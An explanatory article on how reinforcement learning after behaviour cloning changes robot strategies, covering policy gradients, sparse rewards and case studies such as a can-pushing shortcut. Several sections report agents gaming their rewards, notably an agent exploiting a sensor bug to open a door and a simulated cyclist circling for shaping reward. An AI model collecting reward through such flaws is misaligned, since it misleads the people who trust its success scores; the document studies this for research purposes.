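# Do reinforcement-learning agents keep the strategies they are shown? Policy divergence after training on demonstrations

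## Demonstrations, sparse rewards and the two stages of training

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to more of it. In robotics, engineers often add an earlier stage, in which a person or a program performs the task several times and a neural network learns to copy the recordings. Trial and error then begins, usually with a reward that registers only success or failure. The copying stage teaches one particular way of doing the task, which the second stage is not designed to preserve. After both stages, the robot may do the task as it was shown, do it in some other way, or collect the reward without really doing it. The outcome depends on the reward, on how the robot searches for better actions, and on how much of the copied behaviour survives that search.

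### One task as a learning problem

RoboTwin 2.0 is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In one task, a can and a pot stand on a table, and the instruction is to "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot" (as worded in Baidu's quick-start guide, *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*). In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, on this task.

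At every time step the robot is in a state, which here consists of the camera images, the robot's joint readings and the instruction. The robot then takes an action, a short list of numbers that commands a movement. For one arm, seven numbers are enough, six for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper. The simulator then computes the next state. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is written π(a|s), the probability that the robot takes action a in state s, and training adjusts the network's weights to change these probabilities. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, which takes roughly 150 to 230 steps in the can task. A demonstration is the recorded sequence of states and actions from an episode performed by a human or a scripted expert.

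The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at step 150 adds 0.22 to the return, and the same reward at step 200 adds 0.13, so discounting favours the faster of two successful runs. Not every method discounts. Li and colleagues score a whole attempt 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and a slow success counts as much as a quick one.

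### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning is supervised training of the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each demonstrated state. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, write it as a maximum-likelihood problem: choose the weights that maximise

Σ ln π(a|s), summed over all demonstrated pairs of state s and action a.

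Behavioral cloning finds the policy under which the recorded actions would have been most probable. Suppose ten demonstrations pass through nearly the same state, with a robot's open gripper around a can, and in nine of them the next action is to close the gripper. If p is the policy's probability of closing, the log-likelihood of these ten actions is 9 ln p + ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.9. The cloned policy therefore reproduces the demonstrators' habits in their original proportions. For a policy that outputs a single action instead of probabilities, the usual loss is the squared distance between that action and the demonstrated one.

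A well-known weakness of cloning is that the policy learns what to do only in states that the demonstrators visited, and its own small errors carry it into other states. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their cloned policies for a simulated five-fingered hand usually failed. In a hammering task, the policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Li and colleagues, who call this stage supervised fine-tuning, got 28.1% success on the can task from 1,000 demonstrations and 9.4% from 100. The cloning objective also has no term for success, so it penalises a harmless deviation from the demonstrator as much as an equally large one that drops the can.

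### Learning from reward

In the second stage the policy acts, and the reward decides what becomes of its actions. The basic tool is the policy gradient, a direction in which to move the weights so that the expected return goes up:

g = average of ∇ ln π(a|s) × A(s,a), over the states and actions of the policy's own attempts.

The factor ∇ ln π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would make action a more probable in state s. The advantage, A(s,a), is the expected return after taking a in s minus the expected return from s under the policy's usual behaviour. Training therefore makes actions more probable if they turned out better than usual and less probable if they turned out worse.

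Cloning has nearly the same gradient as the plain policy gradient. It also raises the log-probability of recorded actions, but the actions are the demonstrator's and all carry equal weight. Rajeswaran and colleagues put both into one formula, with a weight on the demonstrated actions. When that weight is zero, the formula is the plain policy gradient, and when it is a large constant, the formula reduces to cloning. Much of what follows about lost and kept strategies depends on this weight. The plain policy gradient weights each action by the reward that came after it and has no term for how closely the action resembles a demonstration.

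The expected return is unknown, so the advantage has to be estimated. Li and colleagues use group relative policy optimization, which runs a group of attempts from the same starting situation and compares each score with the group's average. If two attempts in eight succeed, the average is 0.25. Subtracting it gives 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure, and the method divides these values by the group's standard deviation to get the advantages. Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it was useful or irrelevant.

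Many other methods train a critic, a second network that estimates the return to expect from a state, or from an action in a state. A critic that estimates the return from an action, written Q(s,a), can learn from single recorded steps. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, Q(s,a) should equal r plus γ times the critic's estimate for s′ and the action the policy would take there. Training reduces the squared difference between the two. When the only reward comes at the end, the last step before success gets a high value first, then the step before that, and so on backwards. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards the actions the critic rates highest, so errors in the critic's estimates will shift the policy towards the wrong actions.

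Because a critic of this kind learns from single steps, it matters little who took them. The learner can keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which it draws repeatedly. This is called off-policy learning, because the data may come from an older version of the policy, another robot, or a person. In *RL Token* (2026), Xu, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence filled one buffer with steps from a pretrained vision-language-action model, the policy in training, and human operators who took over the controls. On-policy methods instead compute each update from attempts that the current policy has just made. One such method is proximal policy optimization, which *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to a vision-language-action model. Rajeswaran and colleagues judge that off-policy methods need less data when they work,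 but that on-policy methods are more stable. An off-policy learner can use demonstrations as ordinary experience, whereas an on-policy learner does not use them during the second stage unless an engineer adds a term for them to the training objective.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

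D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over the actions a.

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the open gripper is around the can and the policy has only two actions. The cloned policy closes the gripper with probability 0.9 and shoves the can along with probability 0.1. After reinforcement learning, each action has probability 0.5. The divergence of the trained policy from the cloned one is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Exchanging the two policies changes the result to 0.37. If the cloned policy gave shoving a probability of exactly zero, the 0.51 figure would instead be infinite. Some training methods subtract a multiple of this divergence from the objective, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point.

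### Why the reward is sparse, and what that costs

A sparse reward is zero unless the robot completes the task or a stage of it. It is attractive because people can state it. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017) give the example of inserting a wire into a connector, where the reward is +1 if the wire is in and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues needed no formula, since a human supervisor marked each episode as a success or failure.

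The alternative is a shaped reward, which rewards progress along the way, such as each centimetre a plug moves closer to the bottom of its socket. It gives the learner feedback from the start, but it is easy to get wrong. When Vecerik and colleagues tried this distance reward, the robot quickly brought the plug to rest against the outside of the socket, where the distance was small, and never explored around the opening. They could fix this by splitting the reward into an aligning phase and an inserting phase, but the weights needed delicate tuning. A success-only reward gives the robot nothing for stopping partway. Its test for success may still contain a mistake, but there are far fewer places for one than in a shaped reward.

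Sparse rewards give little guidance, so a policy that starts from random movements has to complete the task by accident before it can learn anything. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with the number of things that must go right. Ten moves in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance, all succeed about once in ten billion attempts. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a simulated arm had to carry a block to a point in the air. The comparison method, which used no demonstrations, learned from failed attempts by relabelling each one as a success at reaching wherever the block had ended up. It still never solved the task, because random movements almost never grasp a block. In earlier work, half of the attempts had begun with the block already in the gripper, which made the task the easiest of the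 three tested.

The problem persists with large pretrained models. Li and colleagues took a model with extensive pretraining on robot data and ran reinforcement learning on five RoboTwin tasks without any demonstrations of them. Success was 0% on all five tasks, both before and after. Each attempt's advantage is measured against the group average, so if every attempt scores 0, every advantage is 0 and the gradient vanishes. (Rajeswaran and colleagues had the same problem on three of their four hand tasks.) When the model was first trained on 100 demonstrations of the can task, reinforcement learning raised success from 9.4% to 51.6%; with 1,000 demonstrations, it raised success from 28.1% to 61.2%. The cloned policy can therefore be weak, as long as it succeeds occasionally. On a task with two bottles, where 100 demonstrations gave only 1.2% success, reinforcement learning reached no more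 than 4.3%.

### Five ways in for demonstrations

Demonstrations can enter training at five points:

- As starting weights: behaviour cloning produces a cloned policy, and reinforcement learning begins from it, as in the work of Li and colleagues.
- As replay data: Vecerik and colleagues load the demonstrated steps into the replay buffer before training and keep them there for good.
- As an extra loss: Nair and colleagues add the cloning error on demonstrated states to the objective of the second stage, so that reward and imitation pull on the policy together.
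- As an imitation reward: the learner earns reward for resembling the demonstrations, for example through a fixed payment for every demonstrated step, one of the methods that *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) lists.
- As starting states: some episodes begin partway through a demonstration, closer to the reward, and *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) does this with recordings that contain no actions at all.

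Engineers can combine these methods. Rajeswaran and colleagues use demonstrations both to set the starting weights and to add an extra loss that fades during training. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) uses an imitation reward to train a humanoid robot to walk, and some runs also take starting states from the recording being imitated. A method similar to the extra loss keeps the learner close to the cloned policy instead of the recordings, either through KL divergence or, as Xu and colleagues do, by holding each action near the one the pretrained model proposes.

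The five methods differ in whether they train the final policy to resemble the demonstrator. Starting weights and starting states affect where the search begins, but the objective afterwards is task reward alone. The critic learns from replay data what the demonstrator's actions led to, but the policy is not explicitly trained to repeat them. Only the extra loss and the imitation reward directly encourage resemblance, and only while they are in use.

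### Refinement, replacement, exploit

A strategy is a way of doing a task, such as grasping the can or pushing it. After the second stage, a policy that reliably collects its reward may relate to the demonstrated strategy in one of three ways.

The agent may refine the strategy, keeping it but carrying it out faster or more reliably. Vecerik and colleagues' robots usually learned to insert the object in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrators took. Xu and colleagues raised the success rate on a hard screw-insertion task from 20% to 65%.

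A replacement occurs when the policy completes the intended task using a strategy absent from the demonstrations. In the can task, for example, every demonstration showed the can being grasped, but Li and colleagues' model began pushing it instead.

An exploit is a way to collect the reward through a flaw in the environment or the reward function, without completing the intended task. For example, if the success test measured only the distance between the can and the pot, a policy that dragged the pot to the can would pass.

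Whether a new strategy is a replacement or an exploit depends on what somebody intended, which may not be recorded. The instruction for the can task mentions picking the can up, so on a strict reading a push violates it. But if the instruction is read as a request for a can beside a pot, pushing satisfies it and counts as a replacement. The purpose of the demonstrations is ambiguous in the same way. If an engineer collected them only to help the robot reach its first success, nothing is lost when it stops grasping. But if they were meant to show how to handle the can, perhaps because some cans will be open and full, the robot has lost the behavior they were meant to teach.

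A success rate doesn't show which strategy the robot used. With RLinf, an open-source framework for this kind of training, reinforcement learning reportedly raised a vision-language-action model's success rate on the can task from 9.37% to 83.59%. The robot may have become much better at grasping, or it may have switched to pushing. Either would produce those numbers. To find out which happened, someone has to watch the recordings or log something that differs between the strategies, such as whether the can ever leaves the table.

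## Observed cases in which trained agents left the demonstrated strategy

Researchers have reported agents that refined the demonstrated strategy, replaced it, or found exploits. They most often report that a robot became faster, but speed alone doesn't show whether its strategy changed. A robot that halves its time may have stopped hesitating on the demonstrated route or switched to another route.

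### Robots that got faster

The insertion experiments of Vecerik and colleagues are a fairly clear case of refinement. In simulation, a robot arm had to put a peg into a hole, a drive into a computer chassis, a springy two-pronged clip into a housing, and a flexible cable into a socket. A real arm then learned the clip task. For each task, a person guided an arm by hand through 100 demonstrations, which averaged about five seconds, or 25 steps, each. The arm received a reward of +10 when the plug came within a small tolerance of its goal, which ended the episode. It learned through deep deterministic policy gradient, an off-policy method with a critic, and the demonstrations were added to the replay buffer. The trained policies needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrators, or perhaps 6 to 12 steps instead of 25.

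Vecerik and colleagues measured steps and reward but not the plug's path, so the case for calling this refinement rests on the set-up. The plug was held rigidly in the gripper and the socket stayed in place on the table, so the arm could do little except line the two up and push. Good copying does not explain the speed, since a network that simply predicted the demonstrators' actions performed poorly on every task.

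Real robots show similar gains. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained robots on tasks such as assembling a timing belt and inserting a memory stick, with a human operator who could take over during training. Policies trained with their method, HIL-SERL, finished in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies from HG-DAgger, an imitation method in which a person also steps in to correct the robot. Luo and colleagues expected this result because discounting favours quick successes, whereas imitation has no mechanism for dropping a demonstrator's detours.

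A 44% cut in cycle time is consistent with a new technique, but it shows only that the robot completed the task faster. Luo and colleagues also describe some of the learned policies as open-loop, meaning that the movement runs through without waiting for feedback, and others as closed-loop. These are different ways of controlling movement, and a robot could use either to insert a memory stick in the demonstrated way.

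In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes, using the robot's own attempts, reward feedback and human corrections. On some of the harder tasks, the training more than doubled throughput, the number of tasks completed in a given time, and cut failures roughly in half. Throughput rises both when a robot works faster and when it fails less, so the throughput gain partly reflects better reliability. Neither result is evidence that the robot found a new way to do the tasks. Even if a robot trained like this did use a new technique, it might have learned it from an operator's corrections rather than by trial and error.

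The apparent speed gain also depends on the comparison. *Res-HIL* (2026) tested a method that uses human interventions to improve a pretrained policy on five insertion and cable-handling tasks. Its successful episodes averaged 5.46 seconds. A policy trained by imitation alone averaged 7.73 seconds with 20 demonstrations, but 5.83 seconds with 100, so more demonstrations closed most of the gap without reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL was the fastest method on the three insertion tasks, at 2.04 to 2.65 seconds, but solved neither cable task.

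Engineers can also reward speed directly. In *Z-1*, the Zioneer Robot Team (2026) cloned a vision-language-action model on 1,199 demonstrations of simulated household tasks, then applied group relative policy optimization task by task. Average success over 24 tasks rose from 67.4% to 80.6%. On some tasks, the team multiplied the score for a success by a decay factor for every short burst of actions that came before it. With a factor of 0.95, for example, a success after 10 bursts scores 0.60 and one after 14 bursts scores 0.49. If every attempt in a group succeeds, subtracting the group average gives the slower successes a negative advantage. On a task that involved moving an object from stove to counter, this version shortened the episodes considerably but slowed the rise in success rate. The success rate rose faster when the team instead subtracted the score of the slowest success, which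 gives that success an advantage of zero and the others positive ones.

Pressure of this kind favours the quickest strategy, whether or not it was demonstrated. On the sink and faucet tasks, for example, success rose from 63.2% to 94.3%. A robot can open a tap by gripping the handle or by knocking it with a closed gripper, and *Z-1* reports success rates and step counts, which would look good with either method.

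### A new catch and a returning key

In some cases the agent kept most of the demonstrated strategy and changed one part of it. The oldest is the pancake-flipping robot in Kormushev, Calinon and Caldwell's *Robot Motor Skill Coordination with EM-based Reinforcement Learning* (2010). The robot, a real seven-joint arm with a frying pan fixed to it, had to toss an artificial pancake so that it turned over, then catch it. The researchers guided the arm by hand and initialised the policy from one successful demonstration, because averaging several might have smoothed away the sharp accelerations that a toss needs. The policy was a series of eight spring-like attractors, each of which pulled the robot's hand towards a point. Training could adjust both the point and the stiffness of each spring.

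This experiment used a graded reward that added up terms for how far the pancake turned, how close to the centre of the pan it landed and how high it flew. One toss that turned the pancake only 90 degrees but landed it in the pan scored 0.7, and a full flip scored 0.9. The PoWER algorithm tried random variations of the movement and shifted the policy towards the best attempts so far, in proportion to their returns. After about 50 attempts the robot could flip the pancake.

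The video showed the arm going slack towards the end of the movement and the pan bouncing up and down as the pancake landed in it. Nobody had designed this. With a stiff arm, the pancake would have bounced off the pan and fallen out. Kormushev and colleagues describe the learned skill as a stiff throw followed by a compliant catch. The robot still tossed and caught, as its teacher had, so it refined the demonstrated strategy and added one new technique. The demonstration may have contained little information about that technique, because it was a recording of positions, velocities and accelerations, from which the researchers had to estimate the initial stiffness by regression.

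A video-game agent similarly departed from its one demonstration. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) recorded one game of about 15 minutes, in which they scored 71,500 points with the help of a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They used the recording only as a source of starting states. Early in training, every episode began near the end of the recorded game. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on, the starting point moved earlier, until the agent was playing the whole game. Training used proximal policy optimization with the game score as the reward, and no term in the objective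 favoured the demonstrator's actions.

The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. Much of its game mirrors the demonstration, but it picks up more diamonds. It also replaces one stretch of the demonstrated strategy when a key reappears after enough time has passed, which lets it continue by a different route. Salimans and Chen had not known that keys in the game come back, and they describe this as a feature of the game, not a bug. The rule for moving the starting point compared only scores, so it would accept any detour that scored as well as the demonstrator's route. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistent the results were across runs, so it is unknown how reliably such detours appear.

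### Clearing a table, and pushing a can

In two simulated robotics experiments, the trained agent's strategy for the whole task differed from the demonstrated one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, trained an arm to clear two blocks from a table. Operators recorded 30 demonstrations of less than a minute each with a hand-held motion controller. The task reward was 0.125 for reaching the orange block, 0.25 for lifting it, 1 for stacking it on the pink block and 2 for lifting both off the table. Zhu and colleagues gave equal weight to an imitation reward. It came from a second network, the discriminator, which was trained to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrators' and rewarded the agent for being hard to tell apart from them. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization and started some episodes from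 demonstrated states.

An agent trained on the task reward alone learned faster than one that was also rewarded for resembling the demonstrations, but the second agent eventually overtook it. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a change of strategy. The second agent had found a way of clearing the table that no operator had used, and imitation "gave contradictory signals" until the task reward outweighed it. If this is right, the imitation reward did not hold the agent to the demonstrated strategy, even though it applied throughout training.

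The evidence for it is thin, however. Zhu and colleagues do not describe the new strategy in words and refer the reader to a video. The discriminator received the positions of the blocks and of the gripper relative to them, but not the arm's posture. If it penalised the new strategy, the blocks or the gripper must have moved differently from the demonstrations, because a change in the arm's posture alone would not have been penalised. The account of contradictory signals is an interpretation of the learning curves. On this task, Zhu and colleagues compared only the equal mix, the task reward alone and imitation alone. They tried other mixtures only on block stacking, where nobody reported a change of strategy.

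The can task of Li and colleagues is better documented. The robot grasps the can in all 1,000 demonstrations, but after reinforcement learning it pushes the can instead. Li and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on 1,000 simulated scenes, with eight attempts per group and no penalty on KL divergence from the cloned policy. They call the new behaviour "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut, and mention it in the abstract of the version presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

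In a second pair of tasks, the robot has to place one object to the left or right of another. Every demonstration lifts the object, but the trained model again pushed it. Success rose from 37.5% to 45.3% on the left-hand version and from 28.7% to 37.5% on the right-hand one. These gains are much smaller than on the can task, where success more than doubled, so pushing does not always come with a large improvement.

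Li and colleagues describe pushing as the more efficient solution, which may well be true, but their reward did not measure efficiency. Pushing is absent from the demonstrations of these tasks, but the robot recordings from the model's pretraining may contain some, so the claim that the behaviour is new needs qualifying. Reinforcement learning may have brought back a behaviour the model had already seen. That would still replace the demonstrated strategy, but it would be less surprising.

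No one tried the push on a real table either. Li and colleagues transferred policies for four other tasks from simulation to physical robots, and average success rose from 17.5% with cloning alone to 38.5% after reinforcement learning. A push depends on friction and on where the gripper touches the can, and a real can might tip over where the simulated one slides.

### A door held open by a bug

The exploit occurred in a simulated three-dimensional world that the agent sees in first person. In a task called Wall Sensor Stack, the agent starts in a small room with two blocks and a sensor on the wall. A door leads to a second room, where a large apple gives the reward and ends the episode. The door stays open only while a block touches the sensor. The intended solution is to stack the blocks so that one stays against the sensor while the agent walks through the door.

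Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019), in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, collected 100 demonstrations of this task from three people, who all stacked the blocks. Their algorithm, R2D3, trains a critic on batches that mix the agent's own experience with a small share of demonstrations, and the agent mostly takes the action that the critic rates highest. The agent did not start from a policy cloned from the demonstrations, and the training objective had no term that rewarded resembling them. Training ran for at least ten billion steps.

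The trained agent pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after the block had lost contact, then went to fetch the apple without stacking anything. Gulcehre and colleagues traced this to a bug in the environment. This case is easier to classify than the can because they state plainly what the intended strategy was and that the sensor should not have behaved this way.

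The agent found the exploit despite having a hundred correct demonstrations, and the demonstrations probably helped it do so. Without them, the same learner collected no reward on any of the eight tasks, including this one. Copying the demonstrations alone also failed on all eight. With demonstrations in the buffer, the agent spent more time on relevant parts of the environment, which on this task would mean handling blocks near the sensor, where the bug was.

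The exploit was not apparent from the score either. R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and matched or beat the average demonstrator on four, but Wall Sensor Stack was not among those four. On that task, the agent earned the normal reward for collecting the apple, somewhat less reliably than people did, so its return was not implausibly high. Its learning curve looked like that of an agent still getting better at stacking.

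### The cases compared

| Task | Demonstrations | Reward | Role of the demonstrations | What changed | Evidence of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug insertion | 100 per task | Success only | Replay data | Speed | Step counts |
| Pancake flipping (real robot) | 1 | Graded | Starting policy | The catch | Video |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1 | Game score | Starting states | Part of the route | Video |
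| Clearing blocks | 30 | Staged | Imitation reward, starting states | Whole strategy | Video |
| Moving a can | 1,000 | Success only | Starting policy | Whole strategy | Images of attempts |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 100 | Success only | Replay data | Whole strategy, through a bug | Observed behaviour, no measurement |

The number of demonstrations does not separate the agents that kept the demonstrated strategy from those that left it. Plug insertion and Wall Sensor Stack each had 100 demonstrations, used in the same role and with a similar reward, but only the plug insertion agent kept the strategy. This is weak evidence about the effect of the number of demonstrations, since the tasks differ in nearly everything else and the insertion tasks offered little room for an alternative.

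In only two of the six cases, the pancake and the can, did the agent first learn to copy demonstrations and then train with reinforcement learning, and in the pancake case it kept the basic strategy. The direct evidence that an agent will abandon a whole strategy it has already been copying therefore comes only from the can and the two placing tasks, all from one research group using one model and one simulator. The other cases address the broader question of whether demonstrations used anywhere in training keep an agent to the demonstrated strategy.

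The complete changes of strategy also all happened in simulation. This may be because simulated agents get far more practice (the pancake robot made about 50 attempts, while the Montezuma agent trained on about 50 billion frames) and because simulators have bugs and simplified friction. It may also be because researchers who train real robots tend to choose precise insertion and assembly tasks, which may have only one sensible strategy. It is unclear from these cases whether simulation or the choice of task matters more.

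### Limits of the evidence

People noticed most of these changes in strategy by watching the agent, and none of the reports relies on an automatic measure. An observer can easily see a robot push an object instead of grasping it, but would probably miss a robot that grips the object harder than its teacher did, or one that changes strategy only in a few awkward starting positions that nobody replayed.

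An agent's strategy may have changed even if the paper doesn't mention it. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied group relative policy optimization to a different vision-language-action model and tested it on the placing tasks where Li and colleagues had seen pushing. The success rate rose from 67.2% to 81.2% on the left-hand version and from 61.7% to 78.1% on the right-hand one. As with the can, either grasping or pushing could have produced these rates.

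Even researchers who saw a change in strategy did not report how common it was. Li and colleagues evaluated each task on 100 held-out scenes and could easily have counted how many successes were grasps and how many were pushes. Without that count, pushing could account for nearly every success on the can task or only a handful. Gulcehre and colleagues trained five agents per task from different random starting points, but they do not say how many used the sensor bug. On another task, they did count how often each agent picked up a bat and reached other milestones over 200 episodes.

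Publication also biases the sample toward surprising cases. Researchers are more likely to report an agent that learns to push when every teacher grasped than one that keeps grasping. However, some exploits go unreported because an engineer who notices a faulty success test during development will usually fix it and run the training again, and the published paper then describes only the repaired version. A count of published cases would therefore be a poor estimate of how often trained agents change strategy, and it is unclear whether it would be too high or too low.

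## Why a success-only reward does not fix the strategy

The second stage of training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E is the average over the episodes that π produces. J depends on the policy, on how the environment responds to actions, and on the reward and its discount factor. It does not depend on the demonstrations. If an engineer deleted the recordings after cloning, every policy would have the same expected return as before, and the same policies would be optimal. Starting weights can affect which optimal policy the training reaches, or whether it reaches one at all, but not which policies are optimal. Of the five ways to use demonstrations, only an extra imitation loss and an imitation reward change the objective itself.

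### Ties between strategies

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting. J(π) is then simply the probability that π succeeds. A policy that grasps the can and succeeds 90% of the time ties with one that pushes it and succeeds 90% of the time, and so does any mixture of the two. If a policy grasps with probability p and otherwise pushes, and the two strategies succeed with probabilities G and P, then

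J = pG + (1 − p)P,

and raising p changes J at the rate G − P. When G equals P this rate is zero, so the reward gives no reason to grasp more often or less often.

When several policies are optimal, the starting policy affects which one training reaches. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this for an idealised version of the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much the policy changes, not by how much the weights change. This method converges to the optimal policy nearest the initial one, under a suitable measure of distance.

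Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a similar tendency in ordinary on-policy training with a success-only reward and no KL penalty. In one experiment, a small network labelled handwritten digits, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. It could label a 4 as an 8, for example, so many different policies could achieve perfect accuracy. Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy while moving much less from its starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels.

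For the can, this suggests that training favours the demonstrated strategy, grasping, when grasping and pushing earn the same reward. Suppose a cloned policy tries to grasp in 95% of attempts and to push in the other 5%, and that 30% of the grasps and 60% of the pushes succeed. Successful grasps then make up 28.5% of all attempts and successful pushes 3%. Among policies that never fail, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the cloned policy keeps the successes in these proportions, so it grasps about 90% of the time.

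However, the preference for nearby solutions applies only among equally good ones, so it would not preserve a grasp that fails more often than a push. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a robot model to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers, but they did not test whether it still picked up the can in the same way as before.

### What breaks the tie

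Discounting favours the quicker strategy. Suppose, for illustration, that grasping the can takes 50 steps, pushing it takes 30, and the discount factor γ is 0.98. A grasp that always succeeds is then worth 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.364, and a push that always succeeds is worth 0.98³⁰ = 0.545. A push that succeeds with probability q is worth 0.545q, so a push that succeeds only about 67% of the time is worth as much as a grasp that never fails.

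The break-even probability is γ²⁰, because pushing saves 20 steps. The discount factor therefore determines how much reliability is worth giving up for speed, even if the engineer didn't choose it for that purpose. The break-even probability also depends on how finely the engineer divides time. If the robot chose actions twice as often, pushing would save 40 steps, and at the same γ the break-even probability would fall to 45%.

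A penalty per step also rewards speed, even without discounting. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which trains humanoid robots for shop work, uses a reward of 0 on the last step of a success, −80 on the last step of a failure and −1 on every other step. A successful 50-step grasp then returns −49 and a successful 30-step push returns −29. If a failed push also ends after 30 steps, it returns −109, so a push that succeeds more than 75% of the time has a higher expected return than a grasp that always succeeds. The scheme follows *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, in which Physical Intelligence used no discount factor but trained the critic to predict the number of steps left until success.

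| Reward | Success rate at which a 30-step push equals a certain 50-step grasp |
|---|---|
| Success only, no discount | 100% |
| Success only, γ = 0.999 | 98% |
| Success only, γ = 0.99 | 82% |
| Success only, γ = 0.98 | 67% |
| Success only, γ = 0.95 | 36% |
| −1 per step, −80 for failure | 75% |
| −1 per step, −1,000 for failure | 98% |

A time limit turns slow successes into failures. With a limit of 40 steps, the 50-step grasp always scores 0, so any push that sometimes works has a higher average score. A limit slightly above 50 steps could still lower the grasp's success rate, because a robot that fumbles its first attempt may not have time for another.

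Strategies can also differ in how well they tolerate errors. During training the policy picks actions partly at random, which makes its movements less precise. If each delicate movement succeeds 97% of the time, a grasp that needs ten of them succeeds in 74% of attempts, and a push that needs four succeeds in 89%. A policy that moved precisely might do equally well with either strategy, so both could be optimal. But the policy gradient depends on how well each strategy works under the current policy, so it favors the push.

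### What selected pushing in the can experiment

Li and colleagues used neither a discount factor nor a per-step penalty in the experiment where a robot model learned to push the can, so the figures 0.364 and 0.545 do not apply to it. Under their success-only reward, a grasp and a push with the same success rate have the same expected reward.

Li and colleagues explain the switch partly by noting that grasping and pushing earn the same reward and that a success-only reward doesn't prescribe a procedure, so the model was free to explore other solutions. They add that training reinforces effective behaviours and gradually eliminates less efficient ones. The equal rewards explain why the model could switch to pushing without losing reward, but not why it did. To eliminate less efficient behaviours, training would need some pressure towards shorter attempts, which this reward doesn't provide.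 Something else must have favoured pushing, unless the policy drifted there by chance.

The most likely explanation is the success rate. The cloned policy failed in about 72% of its attempts at the can task, so a strategy that tolerates more error could do much better. The robot's movements were also noisier in training than in evaluation. For training, Li and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.6, which makes the action probabilities more even. At 1.6, a choice between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10% becomes roughly 80% and 20%. In evaluation, the robot always took its most probable action. If pushes tolerate noisy movements better than grasps do, they would have had a larger advantage during training than the evaluation scores suggest. Separate success rates for grasps and pushes would test this, but Li and colleagues do not report them.

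The time limit, which was 200, 400 or 800 steps depending on the task, may also have helped. The can task takes 151 steps on average. A limit of 200 would leave 49 steps after an average grasp, perhaps too few to recover from a dropped can. With a limit of 400, the robot could usually have tried again.

The update rule could also favour short successes, even though the reward does not. It averages over the actions in each attempt, so in the earlier example each action in a 30-step success gets a weight of 1/30 and each action in a 50-step success gets 1/50. An early decision to push would therefore receive about 1.7 times as much credit as an early decision to grasp. Li and colleagues did not test for this effect.

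These pressures all depend on some attempts failing. Li and colleagues discard any group in which every attempt succeeds, because its advantages are all zero. If the robot had learned both to grasp and to push without ever failing, training would have stopped favouring either strategy.

### Hints that leave the optimum unchanged

An engineer might add small rewards for getting closer to what the demonstrator did, but poorly chosen rewards can change the task. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, earning the reward on each lap.

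Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of payment that avoids this. The engineer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. This method, called potential-based shaping, does not change which policies are optimal.

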